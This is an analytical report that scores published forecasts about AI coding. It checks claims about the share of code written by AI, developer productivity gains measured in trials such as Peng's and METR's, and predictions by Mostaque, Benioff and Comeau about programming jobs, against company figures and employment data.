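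A rough calculation rules out the claim that AI wrote 41% of all code. If Copilot wrote 46% of its users' code and 41% of all code, its users must have written 0.41/0.46, or 89%, of all code. By mid-2023 a little over a million developers had activated Copilot, and GitHub had more than 100 million developers. Even if each Copilot user wrote ten times as much code as anyone else, they would have produced about 9% of the code on GitHub, and Copilot would have written about 4%. ChatGPT, then a few months old, would have had to write the rest of the 41%.

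Axios' *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021) had made the same mistake, reporting that Copilot was suggesting about 30% of newly written code in some languages at a time when only testers could use it. The 41% figure has kept circulating since it was corrected. A January 2026 forum post, one of the sources Lenz collected, applies it to all code in 2026.

### One afternoon's work, four percentages

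Even with the right denominator, the share depends on when someone counts the lines. Suppose a programmer accepts 60 lines from an AI tool and types 40. Before saving the work to the project (a *commit*), the programmer deletes 20 of the AI's lines and rewrites another 15. The commit has 80 lines: 40 that the programmer typed, 25 unchanged from the AI, and 15 that the AI drafted and the programmer rewrote.

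- Counting suggestions at the moment of acceptance, AI wrote 60 of 100 lines, or 60%.
- Counting committed lines that came from AI, edited or not, it wrote 40 of 80, or 50%.
- Counting only committed lines that nobody changed, it wrote 25 of 80, or 31%.
- If the employer counts whole changes that reviewers accepted and *merged* into the main product, and labels a change by whether AI took part, the answer is 100%.

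GitHub's figure was based on how often users pressed the tab key to accept a suggestion. Microsoft's "unmodified" measure is stricter. Surveys usually ask people to estimate how much code AI "generated or significantly assisted", which is broader than either.

Figures also differ in whether they cover new code or all the code a company has. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code inside the company's repositories was probably written by software, according to ITPro's *'Developers will need to adapt'*. Taken literally, this is a far bigger claim than saying that software wrote the same percentage of new code. If a company with 100 million lines adds 10 million in a year and AI writes every one of them, AI has written only 9% of the total. Nadella may have been speaking loosely about new code.

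### The measured shares

Google provides the longest series of figures from a single company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as McKenna (2024) reported in Fortune. The share was around 30% in 2025, according to Kanchwala (2026). By April 2026 it had reached 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code (Google, *Cloud Next '26*, 2026).

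According to Dubach, an independent study in Science estimated that AI wrote roughly 30% of the Python functions that US contributors put on GitHub by late 2024. That is close to Google's figure at the time, so Google was not far ahead of other American programmers in 2024. However, the study had to infer which functions AI wrote, and public Python code may differ from companies' private code. Dubach also cites DX, a company that measures developers' work, which put AI's share of production code at 26.9% across 4.2 million developers.

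The gap widened after that. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with two surveys. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked people who write code or manage developers about their own work in 2025. The 979 who answered the question estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code. Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology managers for the software company New Relic, and 67% of them estimated AI's share of their organisation's weekly code at 51% to 75%. Both surveys sampled only people or companies already using AI, so they probably overstate the share for the whole industry.

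AI companies report the highest figures. *Why AI Vendors Claim 80% of Code Is AI‑Generated* (Code Mala Tang) reports that AI generated about 80% of merged production code at Anthropic and about 80% at OpenAI in the first half of 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) cites Anthropic's securities filing, which reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month.

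| Date | Whose code | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google, new code | Over 25% |
| Late 2024 | US contributors on GitHub, Python functions | About 30% |
| 2025 | Sonar respondents, own estimates | 42% |
| Autumn 2025 | Google, new code | 50% |
| April 2026 | Google, new code | 75% |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic, merged production code | About 80% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, code contributions | Over 90% |

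The rows use different definitions, so only Google's can be read as a trend. The figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also a poor guide to how much code AI writes at other companies. Their engineers can use new models before customers can and don't pay retail prices. A bank with decades of old code and strict rules about outside software has neither advantage. The three companies also sell these tools, so a high number is an advertisement, and they choose how to count it.

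A high AI share doesn't show that people write less code than they used to. According to the same Infobae article, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they had still typed as much by hand as they produced in 2024, AI's share would have been 44/45, or about 98%. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026), a post on a technology blog, argues more generally that much AI code goes into software that nobody would otherwise have written, and that people may be writing about as many lines as before.

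Pichai said in October 2026 that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer a useful measure at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). Dominguez (2026) writes in the newsletter article *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* that Pichai judges AI-written code by its rollbacks, the changes that engineers have to undo.

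### Scoring Dohmke and Garman

A straight line from Dohmke's 40% in 2022 to 80% in 2027 gives 64% in 2025 and 72% in 2026. Google was above that line in April 2026. The Sonar respondents, who are closer to the ordinary users Dohmke was talking about, were more than 20 points below it in 2025, even with a more generous definition than his. They expected to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027, which is short of his 80%. The 2022 forecast is therefore behind schedule for AI users in general, though the leading companies are ahead of it. The 2023 version can't be scored because it has no date.

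"If you go forward 24 months from now, or some amount of time," Matt Garman, the new chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, told employees in June 2024, "it's possible that most developers are not coding." He said he couldn't predict exactly when, and that developers would need to know more about what customers want. Business Insider obtained a recording and published his remarks that August. Retellings tended to repeat the 24-month figure without the hedges or the remark about customers.

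As worded, the remark can hardly be wrong, since almost anything is possible after "some amount of time". The useful test is whether most developers had stopped coding by June 2026, in the sense that they rarely wrote code by hand. Coding for less than half the working day can't count as stopping, because most developers were already doing that. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found a median of 52 minutes of coding a day, according to Dubach.

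None of these surveys asked that directly. The closest in time is New Relic's, published on 10 June 2026, in which most managers put AI's share of code at between half and three quarters, leaving at least a quarter to people. The year before, only 51% of professional developers in Stack Overflow's survey used AI tools daily. A 2026 survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer suggests heavier use. Lenz quotes it as finding that 75% of respondents used AI for at least half of their work and 56% for at least 70%. But its readers are probably keener on new tools than most developers, and people who use AI for a task may still write code themselves.

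If Garman's deadline was 24 months, he was probably wrong about most developers, though perhaps not by much, and right about the engineers at a few AI companies. In an August 2025 interview with the YouTube host Matthew Berman, he called the percentage of code that AI writes "a silly metric", because AI can write endless lines of code and fewer lines are often better. He also dismissed the idea of replacing junior staff with AI.

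### Amodei's 90%, and which way the errors ran

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much more specific forecast in March 2025, when coding agents had already begun to appear. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said people would still have to specify what they wanted.

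The six months ended in September 2025. Google was at about 50% that autumn, and Sonar's respondents estimated 42% for the year. The forecast was wrong for code in general, and so was the twelve-month version, since even Google was only at 75% a month after that deadline. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Unless he was counting something else, that is inconsistent with the figure of about 80% for merged production code in the first half of 2026. According to figures in Anthropic's securities filing, its own engineers had passed 90% by September 2026, a year after the six-month deadline.

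The strongest argument for Amodei's forecast is the growth in GitHub commits. If people were committing as often in spring 2026 as a year earlier and AI accounted for the whole fourteenfold increase, AI was behind at least 13 of every 14 commits, or 93%. This is an upper-end estimate, because agents may commit their work in smaller pieces than people do and many of the commits may be to projects that nobody uses. Still, AI could already have been writing most new public code while the typical developer wrote about half by hand. If so, his forecast was off by months rather than years.

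Most of the dated forecasts were too early. Amodei's was early by up to a year at the company best placed to meet it, and by more elsewhere. The 41% claim was also premature, because it gave as current a share that American Python programmers still had not reached more than a year later. Dohmke's forecast of 80% by 2027, however, was too slow for the leading companies. He expected the share to climb as programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions. Google's share instead rose from a quarter to a half in about a year, and to three quarters about six months later, as its engineers moved from accepting suggestions to directing agents.

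## Forecasts that AI would make programmers faster

A rising share of AI-written code matters to employers only if it helps programmers finish more work. Most forecasts from 2023 and 2024 put this gain between 20% and 100%. In company trials, the AI assistants of the time raised output by about a quarter, near the bottom of that range. Coding agents have since multiplied the amount of code people produce, but the best large study of them found only 20% to 30% more finished releases.

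### Three forecasts from McKinsey and one from GitHub

In a June 2023 report on the economic potential of generative AI, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that the technology could be worth 20% to 45% of what companies spend each year on software engineering. McKinsey did not say when it would reach that value.

The same month, *Unleashing developer productivity with generative AI* (Karaci Deniz, Gnanasambandam and colleagues, 2023) described McKinsey's own laboratory test under a bolder headline, that developers can complete coding tasks "up to twice as fast". More than 40 McKinsey developers worked on common tasks over several weeks and recorded their own times. Each did half of the tasks with two AI tools and the other half without. AI saved them 45% to 50% of the time on documenting code, 35% to 45% on writing new code and 20% to 30% on restructuring old code, so the headline figure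 applied only to documentation. On tasks they rated as highly complex, the saving shrank to less than 10%. Developers with less than a year's experience took 7% to 10% longer on some tasks when they used the tools.

A year later, McKinsey's *Navigating the generative AI disruption in software* cited recent estimates that AI could improve developer productivity by 35% to 45%. The 2023 test found the same range for time saved on writing new code. If the figure came from that test, a saving on one activity was presented as a gain for the whole job.

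GitHub made the forecast with the clearest date. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) assumed a 30% productivity gain and 45 million professional developers in 2030, and concluded that AI tools would add the equivalent of 15 million developers by then. The 30% matches the share of Copilot's suggestions that users accepted, and GitHub described this acceptance rate as "representing real productivity gains". But a programmer who accepts 30% of suggestions may save a lot of time or none, depending on how long the suggestions take to read and correct. Reid Hoffman had made the same mistake with his 35% figure.

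### The experiment with 95 freelancers

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) that developers finished a task 55% faster with Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, treats this as the main figure in the early evidence.

In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing website Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that read a request for a file and returned either the file or an error message. It didn't have to handle real network traffic. A program was finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, which the participants could read. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more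 than two and a half hours.

Those who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those who finished without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%, or about 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The averages leave out people who never finished. Copilot users were 7 percentage points more likely to finish, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

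The bigger problem is that participants did not have to understand an existing program, agree on a design with colleagues or find out what a customer wanted, and the tests defined in advance what counted as correct. Peng and colleagues noted that they had not studied large collaborative projects or code quality. Most participants lived in India and Pakistan, and their median income was $10,000 to $19,000 a year, so they were unlike the American developers to whom forecasters applied the result. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though that finding narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

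### Less time and more output

Cutting a task from 60 minutes to 45 takes 25% less time but gives 33% more output, because in three hours a programmer can finish four such tasks instead of three. In general, cutting the time by a fraction r multiplies output per hour by 1/(1 − r). The two percentages are close when the savings are small and far apart when they are large. For example, 50% less time means 100% more output.

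Peng and colleagues confused time saved with productivity gained. They measured a 55.8% reduction in time, but when they considered what their result would mean for the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical occupations, they wrote of "a 55.8% increase in productivity". Their averages imply 2.26 times the output per hour (161/71), an increase of 126%. They also wrote that participants, who guessed a gain of 35%, had underestimated the effect, but they did not establish whether participants were guessing time saved or extra output.

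"Faster" is ambiguous in the same way. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that Copilot users in a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank completed tasks 42% faster than the control group. That could mean they took 42% less time, which would raise output per hour by 74%, or that they produced 42% more per hour, which would cut the time per task by 30%.

McKinsey's first forecast needs the same conversion. A company that does the same engineering work for 20% to 45% less money gets 25% to 82% more work per dollar.

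### From coding to the whole job

Confusing time saved with increased output made several forecasts too low. A larger error usually came from applying a gain in coding to all of a developer's work, which made forecasts too high.

Suppose coding takes up a share s of working time and AI makes it k times as fast. Work that used to fill one week now takes (1 − s) + s/k weeks, so total output rises by a factor of

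1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 45% of a programmer's working time, even instant coding would raise output to only about 1.8 times its previous level. With the 2.26-fold speedup that Peng and colleagues measured, a week's work would take 25% less time and output would rise by 33%. In McKinsey's laboratory tests, AI cut the time needed to write new code by 35% to 45%, which would raise output for the whole job by 19% to 25%.

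The answer depends heavily on s, which nobody knows well. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) quotes a 2019 paper that found estimates of s from 9% to 61% in earlier studies.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2.26 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 45% | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.82 |
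| 61% | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.56 |

The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before and that a piece of software needs as much code as it used to. AI can shorten the rest of the job by helping to find bugs or write tests, or lengthen it by producing more code for people to check. Both assumptions have become harder to defend since agents arrived.

### Trials inside companies

The best test of the assistants that forecasters had in mind took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large, unnamed firm. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an AI assistant that completed code as they typed during their normal work. Cui and colleagues combined the results for 4,867 developers and published them in *Management Science*. Developers who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The standard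 error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most.

*Vibe Coding* describes this 26% gain as roughly half of GitHub's 55%, but that compares extra output with time saved. Measured as extra output, GitHub's gain was 126%. The two results are still compatible, because GitHub's is for a single coding task and the 26% is for a whole job. Under the formula, Peng and colleagues' speedup becomes a 26% gain if developers spent about 37% of their time coding, which is well within the range of published estimates.

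*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomised trial that Google ran with 96 of its engineers, all doing the same realistic task. Those who used AI took about 21% less time, equivalent to 27% more output per hour, though the confidence interval was again wide. The gain was much smaller than that of Peng's freelancers, who also did a set coding task, probably because the Google task resembled work on a company's existing code.

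### METR's slowdown and its follow-up

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, got a very different result in a study that ran from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

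Many people took this to mean that AI slows programmers down, but METR (2025) thought it showed more reliably that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from a tool that could explain or search the code. The result applies to such people and to the tools of early 2025, but it is good evidence against taking anyone's own estimate at face value, including the survey answers behind many company claims.

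Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR (2026) considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because developers who expected the most from AI no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also had trouble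 reporting how long a task had taken.

METR has since tried other methods, each with its own flaw. In January 2026 a researcher there had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues working with the coding agent Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI. By those estimates, the tasks went 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. METR (2026) treats that as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people give agents the tasks that agents do well, including some that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

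In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial in which developers took longer with AI. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Seventeen times the lines, 1.3 times the releases

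Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub for 30 weeks after they started using an AI tool. Because these developers had chosen to use AI, the researchers sought a fair comparison by matching each one with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, before most people could have been using the same tools undetected.

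They counted output at successive stages, from lines of code to commits, pull requests and finally releases (the numbered versions of the software that developers publish). The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, 2022 | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents, 2025 | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
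| Autonomous agents, 2025 | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |
| All three together | 17.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

Interactive agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous ones take a whole task and return a finished change. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the study as eight times the lines of code and 30% more releases, but those figures come from different rows. Interactive agents alone gave about eight times the lines and 20% more releases. The 30% is in the bottom row, with 17 times the lines. That row adds up separate estimates, including one from people who took up autocomplete in 2022, so no single group of developers increased its output by those amounts.

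To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage below and human effort such as reviewing and deciding. How well one can stand in for the other is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A value of zero means that the two are useless except in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to that. If the material from below rises by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the stage's output rises by

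(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where θ is the weight of the material from below. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Suppose θ is one half. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, multiplying it by eight raises it by 26%, and an infinite amount of code also raises it by 26%. Once people can't keep up with reviewing, it makes almost no difference how much more code the agents write.

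Some of the gain in activity may come from timing, because people tend to take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits, while taking up Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. The Docker effect is too small to explain the 109% gain for interactive agents, but it is as large as the whole effect on releases. The release figures also come from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code and by about 1% or less among users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

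Release counts are also imperfect. A version with ten new features counts the same as one with a single repair, so the count may understate how much developers ship. However, the researchers found more new apps in the main app marketplaces since mid-2025 but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. Their data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which many developers work on.

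Public registries where programmers publish packages of reusable code show a similar surge. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that growth in new packages jumped after February 2025, to 23% on the main Python registry and 123% on the main Rust registry. These counts do not establish how much of the new software is usable, or that agents caused the increase.

### Anthropic's code and Anthropic's pace

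The largest claimed gains come from AI companies, whose staff have the newest models. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) published an attempt to work out from this how much more its researchers were getting done overall. The formula it uses is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is the gain for the whole job, β the share of time spent coding before AI, g the speedup in coding, and σ again the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and other work. If σ is zero, this becomes the whole-job formula above, with β for s and g for k.

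With fixed proportions and half of the time spent coding, total output can at most double, and so can the useful amount of code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of it is worth less than the old code. METR's analysis uses the first explanation. If σ is 1, then g is 8 and U is the square root of 8, about 2.8. U stays near 2.8 for a wide range of σ, as long as each line is worth as much as before and people divide their time sensibly.

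Those conditions are doubtful. With the σ of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for a different division of the work, the eightfold increase would require people to code about 270 times as fast. It is more likely that many of the new lines are padding or add little. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who worked both ways added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the estimate of 2.8 is too high.

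For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team reviewed Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

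This is the best evidence of a large gain at a company, but it measures how quickly models improve rather than how much each engineer produces, and model improvement also depends on computing power and research ideas. Doubling the pace is a very large effect for an organisation, though much smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

### Scoring the productivity forecasts

The results are easier to compare with the forecasts after conversion to extra output.

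| Evidence | Tools | What the researchers measured | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | Time on one toy program | +126% |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm | Autocomplete | Completed tasks at work | +26% |
| Google | AI features, 2024 | Time on one realistic task | +27% |
| METR, first trial | Assistants and early agents, 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | −16% |
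| METR, follow-up | Agents, late 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | +22% (returning), +4% (new) |
| Demirer and colleagues | All generations together | Releases | +30% |

McKinsey's range of 20% to 45% of spending, or 25% to 82% more output, barely includes the results of the company trials and the figure for releases. It had no date, so it can't be formally scored, but its lower end was a good guess. No measurement of ordinary developers' finished work supports its upper end. McKinsey's later figure of 35% to 45% for developer productivity is above every central estimate in the table except that of Peng and colleagues, though it is within the uncertainty of the company trials. The claim "up to twice as fast" was true of some tasks, and the words "up to" make it nearly impossible to refute, but it was wrong as a description of the whole job with the tools of 2023.

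GitHub's forecast of a 30% gain in output by 2030 is on pace. The company trials found a gain of 26% from autocomplete alone, and the separate estimates for autocomplete and interactive agents add up to about 30% more releases. Both figures are for developers who adopted AI, whereas the forecast covered all professional developers, including those who use it little or not at all. GitHub's number was reasonable, but its method was poor because it based the forecast on the acceptance rate for AI suggestions, which need not match the gain in output.

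None of these forecasts allowed for a change in the kind of tool. Measured by the same method, interactive agents had three times the effect on commits that autocomplete did, and among early Claude Code users the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The data in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* end in March 2026, so the 30% does not reflect later models. A newer estimate could well be higher, particularly if agents take over more of the reviewing that now slows releases.

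## Forecasts that programming jobs would disappear

Some forecasters predicted that programming jobs would disappear because AI could write code. In 2023, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said there would be no programmers in five years and that many of India's outsourced coders would be gone in one or two. The forecast about India was wrong. The five-year forecast runs to 2028 and will come true only if employment now shrinks by about two thirds a year. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, made a much smaller claim about his own engineers and was right. Josh Comeau, a web developer who argued in 2023 that the jobs would survive, has been right about jobs so far but wrong about much of what he thought AI could not do.

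| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | What the speaker sold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, 2023 | "There's no programmers in five years" | 2028 | Generative AI models | Off pace |
| Mostaque, July 2023 | India's outsourced coders "up to level three" will be gone | July 2025 | Generative AI models | Wrong |
| Benioff, December 2024 | "We're not adding any more software engineers next year" | End of 2025 | AI agents for businesses | Right |
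| Comeau, March 2023 | Front-end developer jobs aren't "going anywhere" | March 2028 | Programming courses | On pace |

Each forecast suited its author's business. Mostaque and Benioff sold AI and expected companies to need fewer programmers or no additional ones. Comeau, who teaches aspiring developers, expected jobs to remain available to them.

### "No programmers in five years"

Mostaque spoke at a symposium on disruptive technology that Goldman Sachs held in London in 2023. According to Goldman Sachs, he called AI "a much bigger disruption than the pandemic" and said that ChatGPT could pass Google's exam for a high-level software engineer. He then predicted, "There's no programmers in five years." He also repeated his mistaken claim that AI wrote 41% of new code on GitHub. The value of Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, depended on investors expecting AI to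 replace a lot of expensive work soon.

Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years* reported that Mostaque also made the forecast on the podcast Moonshots and Mindsets, and later explained that he meant traditional coders. In July 2023 he added that AI would work as a "co-pilot" rather than on its own, that "classical programming" would need fewer people, and that it was an open question whether the rest would be needed for something else.

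This explanation allows two readings of Mostaque's forecast. If a traditional coder is someone who types code without AI, he was predicting how programmers would work, and he may be largely right by 2028. If he meant people who program for a living, he was predicting employment. His London audience had good reason to understand it as a forecast about employment, so this report scores it as one.

Mostaque's forecast is off pace, even with a generous threshold of a 90% fall, since nobody can expect an occupation to reach exactly zero. A 90% fall over five years means losing 37% a year at a steady rate, so about 60% of the jobs that existed in 2023 should have gone by 2025. Mostaque did not name a country, but the United States has the most detailed counts, and developer jobs there rose by about 1% over those two years. Employment in the narrow occupation of computer programmer, which has one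 job for every 18 developers, fell by 13% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, less than half the required pace.

A defender of Mostaque could argue that he expected little change for a few years and then a great deal at once, rather than a steady decline. In London he compared AI to "a really talented intern with a bad memory" and said it might be ready for more senior work once the memory problem was fixed. Coding agents can now work on a large program for hours, which gives this argument some support.

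If the US still has about 1.78 million developers and programmers at the end of 2026, as it did in May 2025, losing 90% of them by the end of 2028 would take a fall of 68% a year. About 560,000 would be left after the first year and 180,000 after the second. That rate is four times the latest yearly fall in computer programmer jobs. Even a drop by half, which few people would describe as "no programmers", would take a fall of 29% a year.

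The employer survey picks up changes too slowly to show in 2028 whether the forecast was right. The household survey will be the better test, because a 90% fall would be far larger than its noise.

### India's outsourced coders

Mostaque made his second forecast in July 2023, on a call with analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. He expected the earliest and largest effect in India, where "outsourced coders up to level three" would disappear within one or two years, while in France "you'll never fire a developer." He thought AI would most affect people who work at a computer and whom "no one ever sees", because the models were "like really talented grads". Whether those people lost their jobs would depend on how easily the law let employers dismiss them.

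He did not say which grading system he meant. At Google and many other technology companies, level 3 is the grade for engineers straight out of university, which fits his comparison with graduates. Outsourcing firms also number their support teams, and level 3 usually means the most expert staff, who fix faults in the code itself. His forecast covered beginners if he meant the first system, but almost everyone who maintains software for a foreign client if he meant the second. The first version is fairer to test because it would be easier to fulfil.

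The two years after the call ended in July 2025. The best available count comes from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, whose fiscal years end in March.

| Fiscal year | Employees | Net increase | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.67 million | | |
| 2025 | 5.8 million | 133,000 | $297 billion (+5.9%) |
| 2026 (estimate) | 5.95 million | 135,000 | $315 billion (+6.1%) |

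The employee totals are from Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, and the yearly increases are from Business Standard. Nasscom made the 2026 estimate in February 2026, shortly before the fiscal year ended. It represents the companies it counts and has an interest in showing a healthy industry, but its figures would have to be wrong by a very large amount for the forecast to be right.

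The figure of five million Indian programmers that circulated in 2023 was close to the staff of the country's whole tech industry, including many people who do not write code, such as call centre workers. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) splits the industry's $315 billion revenue into $149 billion for IT services, $63 billion for engineering and research, $59 billion for business process management (such as call centres and payroll processing), $23 billion for software products and $21 billion for hardware. IT services, which include most outsourced programming, bring in less than half of the revenue.

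Growth in other jobs could not have hidden a loss of coders on the scale that Mostaque described, although it could have hidden a loss of 50,000 or 100,000. If a fifth of the 5.67 million employees in March 2024 were junior outsourced coders, they numbered about 1.13 million. If all of them had gone by March 2025, the remaining 4.54 million jobs would have had to grow by 28% in a year to bring the total to 5.8 million. Industry revenue grew by 5.9%.

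The total also doesn't show a change in who employs Indian programmers. Nasscom names global capability centres, the offices that foreign companies run in India with their own staff, as one of the industry's two main sources of growth. A programmer who leaves an outsourcing firm for a foreign bank's own office in Bengaluru is no longer an outsourced coder but is still in Nasscom's total. Some outsourced jobs may therefore have disappeared without anyone losing work to AI.

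Rajesh Nambiar, president of the Indian technology industry body Nasscom, told reporters in February 2026 that there was "no question" that campus hiring had "come down significantly". Business Standard reported that he linked the drop to revenue and staff numbers no longer growing together. The industry's revenue per employee rose by about 3% in the 2026 fiscal year, before adjusting for inflation.

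The fall in campus hiring is the best evidence for Mostaque's forecast, because an entry grade can empty without any dismissals. If people spend three years in the grade before promotion, and employers had stopped hiring graduates altogether in July 2023, the grade would have lost two thirds of its staff by July 2025. But Nambiar described only a reduction in campus hiring, which would shrink the grade without emptying it.

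In July 2025, the month of the deadline, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest outsourcing firm, announced that it would cut 12,000 jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian IT Recasts Talent Strategy as AI Reshapes Operations* described this as one of the biggest cuts by a large Indian IT company in recent memory, at about 2% of the firm's staff. The cut was about 0.2% of the industry's workforce and less than a tenth of the jobs the industry added that year. Days later Nasscom said that companies were re-evaluating "traditional skill sets" and moving to smaller teams organised around products.

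The forecast was wrong. Companies hired fewer beginners and the largest employer shrank slightly, but the industry was bigger two years after the forecast than before it. Mostaque expected the law to protect programmers least in India, so his error there also counts against his five-year forecast for programmers elsewhere.

### A hiring freeze at Salesforce

Marc Benioff said on the venture-capital podcast 20VC in December 2024 that Salesforce would add no software engineers in 2025, because AI had raised its engineering teams' productivity by more than 30%. Martin (2024), in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*, also quoted him as expecting fewer support engineers, 1,000 to 2,000 more salespeople and a company that would "probably be larger" in five years. He attributed part of the productivity gain to Agentforce, a Salesforce product that businesses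 use to build AI agents. He needed the extra salespeople to explain such products to customers, so his account of Agentforce's benefits to Salesforce also advertised the product.

Within months, he made a much stronger forecast. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers* quoted him on an earnings call in 2025: "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year". Salesforce had about 15,000 engineers. If 8% of them left in a year, the company would still hire 1,200 replacements under a plan to add no engineers, but would end the year with 13,800 if it hired nobody.

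In January 2026 Benioff said he had kept engineering headcount "mostly flat" at about 15,000, according to ITPro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’*. The December forecast was therefore right. The earnings-call version was almost certainly wrong, because without hiring, headcount would have stayed level only if hardly anyone had left. His figure is too round to rule out a fall of a few hundred.

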